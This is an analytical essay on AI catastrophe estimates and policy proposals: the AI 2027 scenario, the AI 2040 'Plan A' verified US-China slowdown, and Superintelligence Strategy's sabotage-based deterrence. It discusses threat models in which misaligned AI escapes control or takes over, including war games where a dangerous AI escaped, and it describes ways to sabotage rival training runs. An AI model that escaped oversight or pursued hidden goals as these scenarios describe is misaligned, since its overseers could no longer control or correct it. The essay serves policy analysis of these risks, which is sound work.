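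### What each author thinks the risk is

In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In a video interview dated 3 April 2025, the day AI 2027 came out, he gave a figure of 70–80%. The figures are close enough that he may not have changed his mind. People usually repeat the later figure without a definition, time span or conditions. If it is unconditional, it already includes his guesses about what governments will do.

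According to one second-hand account, he has also said he would be much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030 than before. If so, a good part of his 70–80% comes from his expectation that superintelligence will arrive soon. Someone who shared his views on alignment but expected slower progress could have a much lower p(doom).

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the probability of catastrophe at about 33% in a March 2023 post explaining why he was less of a "doomer" than some people. In 2025, a reader commented that his estimate was nearer 20%. He may well have become more optimistic, but a reader's comment isn't enough to establish that. Lifland's estimate is about 35–40% in an older list, which is also second-hand and may not reflect his view in April 2025.

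| Author | Estimate | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | June 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | 3 April 2025 | "p(doom)", usually quoted without a definition |
| Eli Lifland | About 35–40%, second-hand | Before the scenario | Not clear |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% | March 2023 | AI kills humanity |
| Thomas Larsen | None found | | |
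| Romeo Dean | None found | | |

The estimates vary widely, even allowing for uncertainty about dates and definitions. Kokotajlo's figure is about twice that of either co-author who gave one. Even the team's lower estimates are high compared with Aschenbrenner's. Alexander's 33% is more than six times the 5% that Aschenbrenner gave in the same month.

We have some reason to think Kokotajlo means what he says. When he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours says this meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. Whether or not he eventually lost the shares, he was prepared to lose them to speak freely, and few people would do that for a belief they didn't hold.

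But this doesn't make 70% a better estimate than 30%. Many of his colleagues had seen the same technology and stayed, and some were presumably just as sincere. His record as a forecaster is more relevant. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, he foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning (models working through a problem in words before they answer), training runs costing $100 million and broad controls on chip exports. He also got a good deal wrong, as he readily says. But those predictions were about what companies and governments would do over a few years, so they don't test his view of whether superintelligent AI would turn against people.

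### How they could sign the same scenario

It may seem odd that someone at 33% and someone at 75% could both put their names to a story in which everyone dies. But choosing the most likely story is different from saying how likely it is. Suppose one author gives AI takeover after a race a probability of 30%, and divides the other 70% equally among four quite different futures in which humanity survives. Each of those gets

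70% / 4 = 17.5%.

Takeover is still the most likely single story, although this author thinks humanity will probably be fine. A second author who gives takeover 75% would choose the same story. They could work out the plot together for months without settling their disagreement about the risk. (The numbers are made up, and none of the authors has published a breakdown like this.)

Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team tried to choose what they thought most likely on the points that mattered most, such as misalignment and the government's involvement. Nearly everyone on the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for AI to automate all human work, or close to it. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give Agent-4 particular goals, and Lifland recalls thinking there was maybe a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would end up with goals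 of that kind.

Readers also can't infer much from a scenario set in 2027 about the risk if AGI arrives later. AI 2027 explains in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. Someone could think that AI built in a rush in 2027 would probably kill everyone, but that it had a good chance of arriving later and more safely. Their overall p(doom) would have to average over both possibilities.

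The authors also contributed very different amounts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen worked on the scenario full-time, and Dean joined part-time to forecast computing power and security. Alexander was a part-time volunteer, as he explains in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), and rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. The content was mostly theirs, so I would be wary of inferring his views on the details from the finished text.

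The authors did all have to find it plausible that AI could automate AI research within a few years, that the resulting systems could be misaligned without anyone being able to prove it, and that fear of China could persuade a company to use them anyway. Lifland also thinks they would all agree that the people in the slowdown ending could not be very confident that things would go well. They could still disagree widely about how often such a gamble would succeed.

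### Why they call it a forecast

*AI 2027* says in its introduction that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is to predict accurately. The authors repeat the warning just before the reader chooses an ending, and again at the end of the slowdown branch. They do not endorse many of the choices in either branch. They think the committee is right to vote for the slowdown, but they would not follow the rest of that ending as a plan.

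They also consider the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. In *AI 2027* they call this ending their best guess at how humanity might "successfully muddle through", which would take luck, an intense technical effort and decent people winning the struggles for power. They add that many people, notably at OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to be aiming for something similar, and ask those companies to write out what success would look like.

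In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the institute's researchers, speaking for himself, praises the scenario but finds only the race ending realistic. He thinks the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Someone interviewed in the 80,000 Hours video similarly complained that a short delay followed by AI solving alignment looked like a fantasy. The scenario's authors disagree with these critics less than it might seem, since they had already warned that the slowdown ending needs luck.

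AXRP's host asked Lifland why the team had included an ending that they thought less likely and would not recommend. Lifland said they wanted to work out what success would look like, assuming it happened, and which decisions separated it from failure. He said they also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were, and hoped that two endings would appeal to more readers.

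Lifland says the team first tried to write a safer ending, one that would still turn out well if alignment took much longer than the two or three months it takes in the published ending. They could not find a version that seemed realistic, because it would have required more cooperation between the US and China than they found believable. I think this is the most telling part of his account, since it suggests that a high p(doom) can come from doubting that governments will give researchers enough time to solve alignment, as well as from thinking that alignment is hard.

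The slowdown ending has most of what Aschenbrenner recommends: the government takes a large role, the country's computing power goes to one project, that project spends its lead on safety, and America wins. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think this might work but that it would be reckless to rely on it. Aschenbrenner's remedy for a short lead is to build a longer one, while the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't offer a full remedy.

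In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), the journalist Jasmine Sun describes critics who say that the AI 2027 scenario uses its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable and hides how much people can still change. Kokotajlo replied that he wrote it as his best guess, not to prove that everyone will die. He called the probability of events happening exactly as described "extremely small" and wanted other people to write competing scenarios. The team ran a contest for these, but it drew only about 15 entries, mostly poor.

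I find him believable about his intentions, but readers may not respond as he intends. Lifland says the team also chose a story because it would reach a wide audience and make the danger feel more real than an abstract argument would. A vivid story can easily leave readers more certain than its authors are, even with several warnings and a second ending.

### What they recommended in 2025

AI 2027 recommends very little. It promises later policy recommendations that will be "quite different from what is depicted here", and directs readers to an op-ed in the meantime. Kokotajlo's best-known earlier policy proposals were about transparency. In October 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball called for AI companies to tell the public about major new capabilities, the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models are safe. They also called for legal protection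 for whistleblowers.

These measures would help in the scenario *AI 2027* describes, where the public learns that Agent-4 exists only through a leaked memo, but they would not stop anyone from building it. Kokotajlo was asking companies to disclose more about a technology that, by his own estimate, would probably lead to catastrophe.

In a 2025 question-and-answer session, a reader asked the AI 2027 team what it would take for them to call publicly for a pause. The reader said that most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had reacted with despair and felt unable to do anything about it. The team answered that people could and must do a great deal, and that one of its next projects would be a "playbook" for governments and AI companies. The team said it might even agree with the reader, depending on what the reader meant by a pause. It gave the example of the scenario's slowdown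 ending, which centres on slowing AI down at around the level of AGI in order to rebuild it more safely.

This answer is consistent with the warnings in the scenario, since the authors had always endorsed the decision to slow down. But it left out most of what a government would need to know, including how long a pause should last, whether the US should begin one alone, and what China would have to do in return. "Slow down around AGI" could mean three months of repairs during a race or ten years of cautious development, and someone who supports one might well oppose the other.

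### Whether they should have demanded more

Other readers made a cruder version of the complaint. One asked why the authors weren't backing a terrorist campaign against AI researchers if they really believed that AI might kill everyone by 2030. The reader was implying that anyone who really believed this would do more than give interviews and take part in online discussions.

Several people replied, at least some of them readers uninvolved in the project. They rejected violence as reprehensible and thought it would fail. One pointed out that mainstream climate activism has achieved far more than eco-terrorism. Others listed better ways to avert a catastrophe, including an international agreement, a peaceful mass movement, a strike by AI company employees and a technical breakthrough. One person argued that a greater danger doesn't necessarily call for a more dramatic response, and that even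 if nuclear war were likely within five years, publishing the right papers in Washington might be among the most useful things a person could do.

I think this is correct, because a high p(doom) means a lot is at stake but doesn't make a bad plan work. If a violent campaign discredited everyone who worried about AI, it would raise the risk, whether someone's p(doom) was 5% or 75%. So the authors' refusal to support such a campaign is no evidence that they are insincere.

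The reply is a much weaker answer to the reader who asked about a pause. Calling for one is legal and peaceful, and plenty of people who worry about AI had already done it. The team may have had reasonable grounds for holding back. A forecast is more credible when its authors aren't using it to promote a policy, and demanding a pause might have alienated the officials they most wanted to reach. They had also just tried and failed to write a believable story in which a long slowdown works, so it would have been awkward to campaign for one.

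But on the team's own view, waiting lost a lot of valuable time. In the scenario, Agent-4 appears 29 months after publication. The team released its full recommendation, a verified slowdown agreed between the US and China, in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), when 15 of those months had passed. By then the team had moved its expected dates later, so it may have had more time than the scenario suggests, but it could not have counted on that in April 2025.

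## AI 2040: the slowdown that the AI 2027 team recommends

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the recommendation that *AI 2027* had promised. It is another dated scenario, but this one describes what the team thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each can check that the other is keeping to the deal. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. The team's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as the least bad plan the team currently knows of.

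Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, four of the five *AI 2027* authors, also signed *AI 2040*. A forum post, *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, lists them with two new authors, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Dean led the research on verification and Halstead modelled secret AI projects, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Scott Alexander also wrote some of the text. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains that he and the team left his name off because he had contributed less than he did to *AI 2027* and wanted more freedom to discuss the plan. He still supports the plan, which he calls "our best hope to do something actually good" in the same post.

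The scenario combines recommendations with forecasts. Alexander says the authors decided that the American government would make only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to thwart it. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded at the end of July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the main proposals are recommendations and that nearly everything else is a forecast of what would follow if governments adopted them. For example, the US in the scenario pays its own citizens a larger share of the wealth from AI than it pays foreigners. The authors expect this but would prefer equal shares in the long run.

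### Five options for a president

AI is the main issue in the story's 2028 election, and the new president has five plans to choose from:

- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing": American companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can, and the government puts AI in charge of weapons and factories to stay ahead of China.
- Plan C, or "burn the lead": the US still races, but spends some of its lead on safeguards. These have to be modest, because a delay of more than a few months would let China win.
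- Plan B: the US does the same and also tries to degrade China's AI, for instance by sabotage.
- Plan A: the US and China make a verified deal to slow down.
- Plan S, or "shut it all down": governments stop anyone from creating new AI models. In the authors' version, people can go on using the existing ones.

The US might try to negotiate before falling back on Plan B, C or D. In the short scenarios for those plans, the talks fail because the US won't let China verify that the US is complying.

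Aschenbrenner's proposal and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* come closest to Plan C. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. He expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. He considers Plan S much more reasonable than C or D.

### The four principles of Plan A

Kokotajlo considers buying time the most important principle. Companies could keep improving AI at roughly the pace of recent decades, but they could not hand AI research over to AI systems and let it accelerate. In the story, development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up verification. It then continues cautiously until the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts at almost every profession, and the countries hold it there. During this period, companies would have AI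 systems monitor one another, would constantly test those defences, and would use expert-level AI to work on alignment.

Kokotajlo thinks AI of this kind would be strong enough to transform the economy but still weak enough for people to control. The pause has no fixed end, so governments could extend it if researchers had not solved alignment by 2040. The team did some modelling of the best length for the slowdown, which he recalls came out at about ten years, but he would want governments to adjust the length as they learned more.

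The slowdown in AI 2040 is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. By 2032 or 2033 the economy is growing at about 85% a year, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year because they find anything faster destabilising. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The rest live on a "citizens' dividend", which governments fund by selling a limited number of permits for chips and robots. AI 2040 projects such high growth because it treats expert-level AI as a second workforce that grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots. If that workforce turned out to be less useful than people in many jobs, the plan would allow the same time for safety but produce much less wealth to share. Kokotajlo expects people to enjoy the wealth but to find the social changes "bewildering and scary".

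AI 2040's second principle is total research transparency. Companies would publish the logs of the data centres where they train AI, so that anyone could see how a model was built and what goals its developers had trained into it. Customers' conversations would stay private, in separate data centres. Companies would also keep the finished models to themselves, so that a terrorist could not take one and remove its refusal to help build weapons.

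The authors hope that publication would speed up alignment research and expose cheating. It would also make it harder for a chief executive or a president to give AI systems secret loyalties. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo argued for full publication because auditors can be corrupt, may not understand what they are looking at, and eventually leave. He would still be very happy with independent auditors who had real access if full publication proved impossible.

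Transparency would end the US lead in algorithms, because China could read the recipes for American models. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence already has most of them. In return for this concession, the deal in the story preserves America's advantage in computing power.

*AI 2040* also recommends that AI spread widely, with companies in many countries reaching about the same level. It expects this to happen once nobody can run an intelligence explosion and everybody can read the research. Here Plan A is nearly the opposite of *Situational Awareness*, which recommends that one well-guarded project be as far ahead as possible so that it has time to be careful. *AI 2040* opposes any project getting far ahead, partly because whoever led it could become a dictator and partly because countries about to fall hopelessly behind might start a war.

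Some critics have accused the AI 2027 team of proposing a global regulator, which Kokotajlo calls the misconception that bothers him most. Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies. Other governments can see what it allows and can argue, bargain or threaten if they object.

Finally, progress should be reversible. If the deal collapses, the countries should be left with roughly the computing power they had when they signed it.

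### How each country would check on the other

Verification may be possible because rapid AI progress takes enormous numbers of chips, and most of these are in buildings that are hard to hide. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters is in large data centres owned by big companies. The US and China would publicly declare what computing power they have and let each other inspect it.

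Alexander explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and station inspectors there to check that they did. Officials would find the chips already in use by looking for giant data centres and following the manufacturers' sales records, which the authors estimate would locate 98.5% of them. All the chips would then go into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could check that monitoring devices were in place and that nobody had tampered with them.

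Much of this equipment is at an early stage, but Kokotajlo says the plan doesn't have to wait for it. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres and checking by touch that the chips were cold. That would be very expensive, because the chips would be idle and earning nothing, and a crash programme to build monitored data centres might take 6 to 18 months. It would be much cheaper to develop kits in advance that let existing data centres serve customers but not train large models. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more.

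A government that wanted to cheat would have to use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed, so the declared data centres would have about 65 times as much computing power as everything hidden. The authors estimated how much electricity a secret project would need, and how fast its research would go, if the Chinese Communist Party built it beneath a hydroelectric power station with smuggled chips. Alexander says a project that small would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

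Kokotajlo argues that people who think a hidden project could move much faster should be even more frightened of the world as it is. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the big companies could do it in a few months with all of theirs. This is a good argument that doing nothing is dangerous, but if small projects were that capable, Plan A would probably fail too, though later.

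### What would happen to the data centres if the deal failed

Plan A could make a later race worse. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and if the deal broke down, they could use all of them to race. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 but, with the extra chips, might be only a month away by 2033.

*AI 2040* proposes giving the US and China the means to destroy each other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. In his survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM, the deterrence scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

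AI 2040 recommends using two methods together to let the US and China stop each other's AI chips from running. In the first, new American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips depend on a code from the US. Politicians might suspect that somebody could hack such a system. The second, cruder method is to build the data centres abroad, with the American ones in a country such as Mongolia and the Chinese ones in a country such as Canada. Each country could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before the soldiers reached them. Seizing them would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres just outside Washington.

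Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in an interview why Canadians would agree to host a rival power's data centres on those terms. He replied that some country would, in return for money and a say over how AI develops. But he worries that the parties might fail to agree on who can destroy what.

AI 2040 recommends making the destruction of data centres very expensive for the country that orders it, which would have to expect to lose its own new data centres in return. Otherwise governments might threaten it over tariffs. Destruction would be a last resort against something like an intelligence explosion, and governments would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

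### How likely the authors think success is

In a supplement to *AI 2040*, each author made quick guesses about the plan's prospects. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that their estimates of the probability that governments will carry out Plan A or something like it range from about 5% to 20%. Even if governments do, he put the chance of "total catastrophe" at something like 15%, and said that different authors have different answers. He compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and the odds are similar, since one chamber in six is about 17%.

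Without a deal, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current race conditions. He also thinks researchers could probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A really well, but overall he thinks they won't solve it in time.

Neither *AI 2027* nor Kokotajlo's earlier p(doom) of 70–80% provided these conditional estimates, which show that he expects policy to make a very large difference. The two estimates may not be directly comparable, because "more likely than not" describes loss of control, while "total catastrophe" may also cover outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship. If it does, the plan would reduce the danger by more than the estimates suggest. The 15% is also only a rough figure, since it is his recollection of a range of quick guesses.

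The 5–20% estimate is low because the plan needs several unlikely things to happen at once. Kokotajlo names a major deal with China, a government that makes companies go much slower than they could, and total transparency, which he suspects is the least likely of all. He doesn't go lower because governments can change their minds quickly. His team has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. The US and China agreed to a drastic shutdown in a good number of them, though usually after a dangerous AI had escaped. Lawfare reports that he has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, so the figure in the supplement may be out of date.

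Mowshowitz quotes him as saying it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander adds that when a crisis comes, governments use whatever plan is ready. Both are fair reasons to publish a plan with a 5–20% chance of adoption. But someone who has to act before a crisis would also want to know which parts are worth adopting on their own. The team does list some smaller steps, including funding for verification hardware, protection for whistleblowers, chip tracking and more AI experts in government.

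### Why they don't choose Plan S

Plan S looks safer than Plan A because nobody would be building the systems that could cause a total catastrophe. Someone who thinks Plan A carries a 15% risk of that outcome might be expected to prefer Plan S. It would also spare people the upheaval of the 2030s, which Kokotajlo calls "a genuine point in favour of Plan S".

Kokotajlo's main answer is that a shutdown (Plan S) probably wouldn't last. A new president could cancel it, and the race would start again with the alignment problem still unsolved. Plan A might break down as well, but it would produce years of safety research first, and it only has to hold until that research succeeds. The authors therefore compare Plan A's 15% risk with the risk from Plan S, including whatever would happen after it collapsed, rather than with zero. Kokotajlo gave no figure for the Plan S risk in the interview, so it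 is hard to tell how close he thinks the choice is.

Alexander supports this with the history of arms control. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. These examples show that agreements often fail, but they don't clearly favour Plan A. The START treaties lasted longer than Plan A needs to, and a shutdown that lasted as long would delay superintelligence well past 2040. Plan A also requires much more than those agreements did, including the publication of very valuable secrets.

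A second consideration is that a cheater's secret project, though slow, would eventually overtake the open projects if they had stopped entirely. Under Plan A, governments could let the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead. Technology outside the deal would also improve. Alexander fears that a dangerous AI might one day need no more hardware than a university has, and that inspectors could not then enforce a ban.

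The authors also want the benefits of AI. Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035, and points out that delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help protect against, such as engineered pandemics. If that exposure were the only consideration, he thinks waiting decades would be justified, but not centuries.

The war games offer a little evidence that a pause alone can go wrong. In roughly two of them, governments cut the computing power available for AI but did not open up the research, and safety work made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. About ten games went much better on average, but they began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and getting them interested is the hardest part. The games can't show how likely alignment is to succeed, because whoever plays the AI decides whether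 it is aligned.

Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal stable for decades. His choice depends much more on how long agreements last than on whether a 15% risk is acceptable. In the LessWrong comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, one of the authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The authors think that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause would be regulators wrongly approving a dangerous AI, probably in the first few years while they were still learning. Kokotajlo advises anyone who is really afraid of that to support Plan S.

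### Whether the US should wait for China

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the scenario in his essay *Selective optimism*. He argued, among other things, that domestic concerns might shape each country's AI policy more than the race between them does. Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He told 80,000 Hours that the scenario is "too DC-brained" because it assumes the US can't regulate AI until China does the same, although much of the American public already wants strict rules whatever other countries do.

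Less than three weeks after publication, he said he wished the story had begun with the US regulating its own companies and then asking China to match it. China might take the offer more seriously if the US had already accepted limits itself. Starting earlier also matters because his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the deal in the story begins in 2029. If his median is right, the published version of Plan A would come too late to serve its purpose.

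He suggested requiring the leading companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training, which he thinks now use about half. He guessed that this might slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks it would help China catch up only a little, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American work. He stressed that he had not studied the idea in detail. Whether China would then agree to a deal still matters despite Ngo's argument, because Kokotajlo still wants an international agreement to follow.

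### The danger of accumulated computing power

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, has criticised the plan to keep building data centres. He compares the stock of unused computing power to dry tinder. Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to remove that stock if the deal fails, but Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. A country under nuclear attack has little to lose by retaliating, whereas a country that destroyed a cheating rival's data centres would lose its own as well. China might therefore cheat and bet that the US would not wreck its own economy in response.

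Davidson would do the reverse of Plan A and limit new data centres while letting algorithms improve. If that deal broke down, companies would first have to build the extra data centres, which takes time.

Kokotajlo admitted that the problem worries him, but replied that governments would decide against destroying the data centres only if they judged the danger to be fairly small, and that the world would still have gained several years of safety research. This is too optimistic, because by the mid-2030s almost everyone in the story lives on income from AI, so a government might hold back even if it thought the danger was large. Every year, countries would lose more by destroying the data centres, and the data centres could do more harm in a race. As he points out, the larger loss gives both countries a stronger reason to keep the deal, but it also makes the penalty for breaking it less believable.

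He has better arguments against Davidson's alternative. People can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. New kinds of AI may also be more dangerous than more copies of a familiar kind, because safety methods designed for the familiar kind can fail on them. And safe AI may need more computing power. If the only trustworthy design needed ten times as much as the alternative, a world with plenty of chips could still run it.

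The choice depends partly on what would happen without a deal. If a chip shortage would have kept any intelligence explosion slow, Plan A could create a new danger by removing that shortage. If an explosion would be fast anyway, as Kokotajlo expects, the extra chips matter less and the years of research matter more. He called Davidson's version "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, who favours a similar plan, thought limits on chips alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

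### Critics who want a longer halt or less publication

Other critics think Plan A is much too fast. One reader in the same discussion thought that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The reader wanted a halt long enough for biotechnology to make people smarter, and for those people to decide what to do about AI. An author replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least two generations, even with a strict ban on AI. He also doubted that smarter people would necessarily be more careful. But someone who thinks alignment is that hard would see the two-generation estimate as a reason for a longer halt.

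Another reader objected to publishing the research. Breakthroughs in AI have usually spread because researchers shared them freely, and this reader feared that they would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres could not stop that. The reader put the probability of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the companies carry on roughly as they have, and proposed treating AI research more like nuclear weapons research. Only people with security clearances would work on it, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, and sharing results with outsiders would be a serious crime.

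Several people replied that Plan A already includes measures to slow down algorithms, and that most progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power to test them. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public and independent scientists to judge whether a new model was safe. One participant pointed out that if officials from both countries knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out, and the deal could no longer be enforced. The author who answered this critic was open to the stricter version if it had enough political support and somebody found a way to limit the harm to public debate.

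How much publication adds to the risk depends on how likely such a breakthrough is. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the team's modelling argued that sudden leaps in efficiency at small scale have been rare, and said he would worry more if Plan A gave people new reasons to look for one. Arguably it does, because a government with a hidden project and very few chips would badly want an algorithm that needed fewer. Under total research transparency, that government could also read everything the rest of the world had discovered.

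## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence instead of a moratorium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if either the US or China tried to dominate the world with AI, the other would sabotage the attempt, and that knowing this would deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under Plan A, the two countries would destroy each other's data centres only if their deal broke down, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage from the start, before any deal.

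Superintelligence Strategy's first author, Dan Hendrycks, said in 2023 that he thought an AI catastrophe was more than 80% likely. The paper nevertheless dismisses a moratorium on AI development as unworkable and recommends that the US compete with China in chips, drones and AI-enabled weapons.

### The danger of automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If its owner made 10,000 copies, they could in theory do the work of a million researchers. The authors don't assume that progress would speed up nearly that much, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

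Superintelligence Strategy considers losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best safeguards that exist. Safeguards for current systems are unreliable, and developers can't repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion without risking disaster. The paper compares control to steering a large institution that keeps drifting from its mission, and says it is a mistake to treat control as a puzzle that researchers could solve once. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks researchers can solve alignment.

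Superintelligence Strategy says a country that kept control of its AI might gain a "strategic monopoly", or complete dominance over its rivals. Like Aschenbrenner, it says superintelligence could let a country disarm a nuclear rival, and that superintelligence might also design a missile defence that made retaliation impossible. Unlike Aschenbrenner, it argues against trying to get superintelligence first.

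### How MAIM works

Suppose China learns that an American project is about to start a recursion. China is in danger whether or not the Americans can control it. Let p be the chance that they lose control, L the harm to China if they do, and D the harm to China if they keep control and dominate it. The expected harm to China from letting the project go ahead is

p × L + (1 − p) × D.

If L is 100 and D is 80, the expected harm is 82 when p is 10% and 98 when p is 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument for MAIM doesn't require governments to agree about alignment. A government that thinks alignment is easy has almost as much reason to sabotage its rival as one that thinks alignment is hopeless, provided it believes the rival's project could produce a decisive advantage.

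Not every dangerous ability would provoke sabotage. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a Lawfare podcast interview from the same month as the paper, Hendrycks said that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses probably wouldn't provoke it, because biological weapons appeal more to terrorists than to superpowers, which have better weapons. Some cyber abilities might provoke sabotage, and so might an AI that could locate submarines.

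Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of possible attacks, which a government could escalate as needed:

- Spies find out what the rival project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- Insiders tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI disappoints. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme.
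- Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- The military strikes the data centre, though the authors think this is probably unnecessary.
- In dire circumstances, the government threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or turns to wider hostilities.

The authors doubt that a country could protect its AI project from attack and sabotage. Countries can't currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

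Superintelligence Strategy calls MAIM the default because it needs no treaty. States only have to recognise the situation they are in. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". Hendrycks was more careful in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. He said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already talking about such things. He expected more officials to think this way once AI became too important to ignore.

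MAIM is the default in the sense that both governments have the means and a motive for sabotage. Deterrence also requires each to believe that the other would act, and by Hendrycks's account that belief had not yet formed. The paper mentions several corporate projects that aim eventually to build superintelligence, and the prospect of sabotage had evidently not deterred them.

### Keeping the standoff stable

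Hendrycks and colleagues also think the US and China would need to maintain MAIM in three ways. The two countries should make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should put data centres far from cities, because disabling a power plant that also serves a city would hurt millions of people and might bring a much harsher response. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres. As a precedent, the paper cites the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which kept the US and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons so that neither would dare to strike first.

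This leads Hendrycks to disagree with Aschenbrenner about secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants to lock Chinese intelligence out of American AI research. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that American AI is "basically an open book" to China, which could read the companies' internal messages through a single unknown flaw in Slack. He also said that many of the companies' top researchers are Chinese nationals whom Beijing could pressure through their families. Keeping a superpower out would take many years, and the companies would lose much of their workforce. It would also make the standoff less stable, since a government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. Hendrycks pointed to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to inspect each other from the air.

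I think he is right that MAIM needs this openness. But if China can see enough of a project to know when to sabotage it, China can probably also see enough to copy it, which is a major concern for Aschenbrenner.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM would do little to deter terrorists, who have no large AI projects to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation for them, modeled on controls on uranium and nerve gas. Governments would track advanced AI chips through export controls and features that report a chip's location, and would check that owners had scrapped old ones. Companies would guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of their most capable models against theft by rogue actors. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen those orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks thinks the US and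 China could cooperate on this even as rivals, because neither gains from giving terrorists better weapons.

The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, is mostly about a country's strength relative to its rivals. It covers chip factories, drones, AI in the armed forces, immigration for AI scientists and laws for AI agents. Hendrycks's main worry is Taiwan. He told Frazier and colleagues that the US and China were roughly tied in AI, except that China could build power plants faster and the US had better access to chips. Companies in Western-allied countries add more than 90% of the value in the AI chip supply chain, but the chain ends in Taiwan. He said many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more, and that an invasion would wipe out the American advantage. Chip factories outside Taiwan would protect against that.

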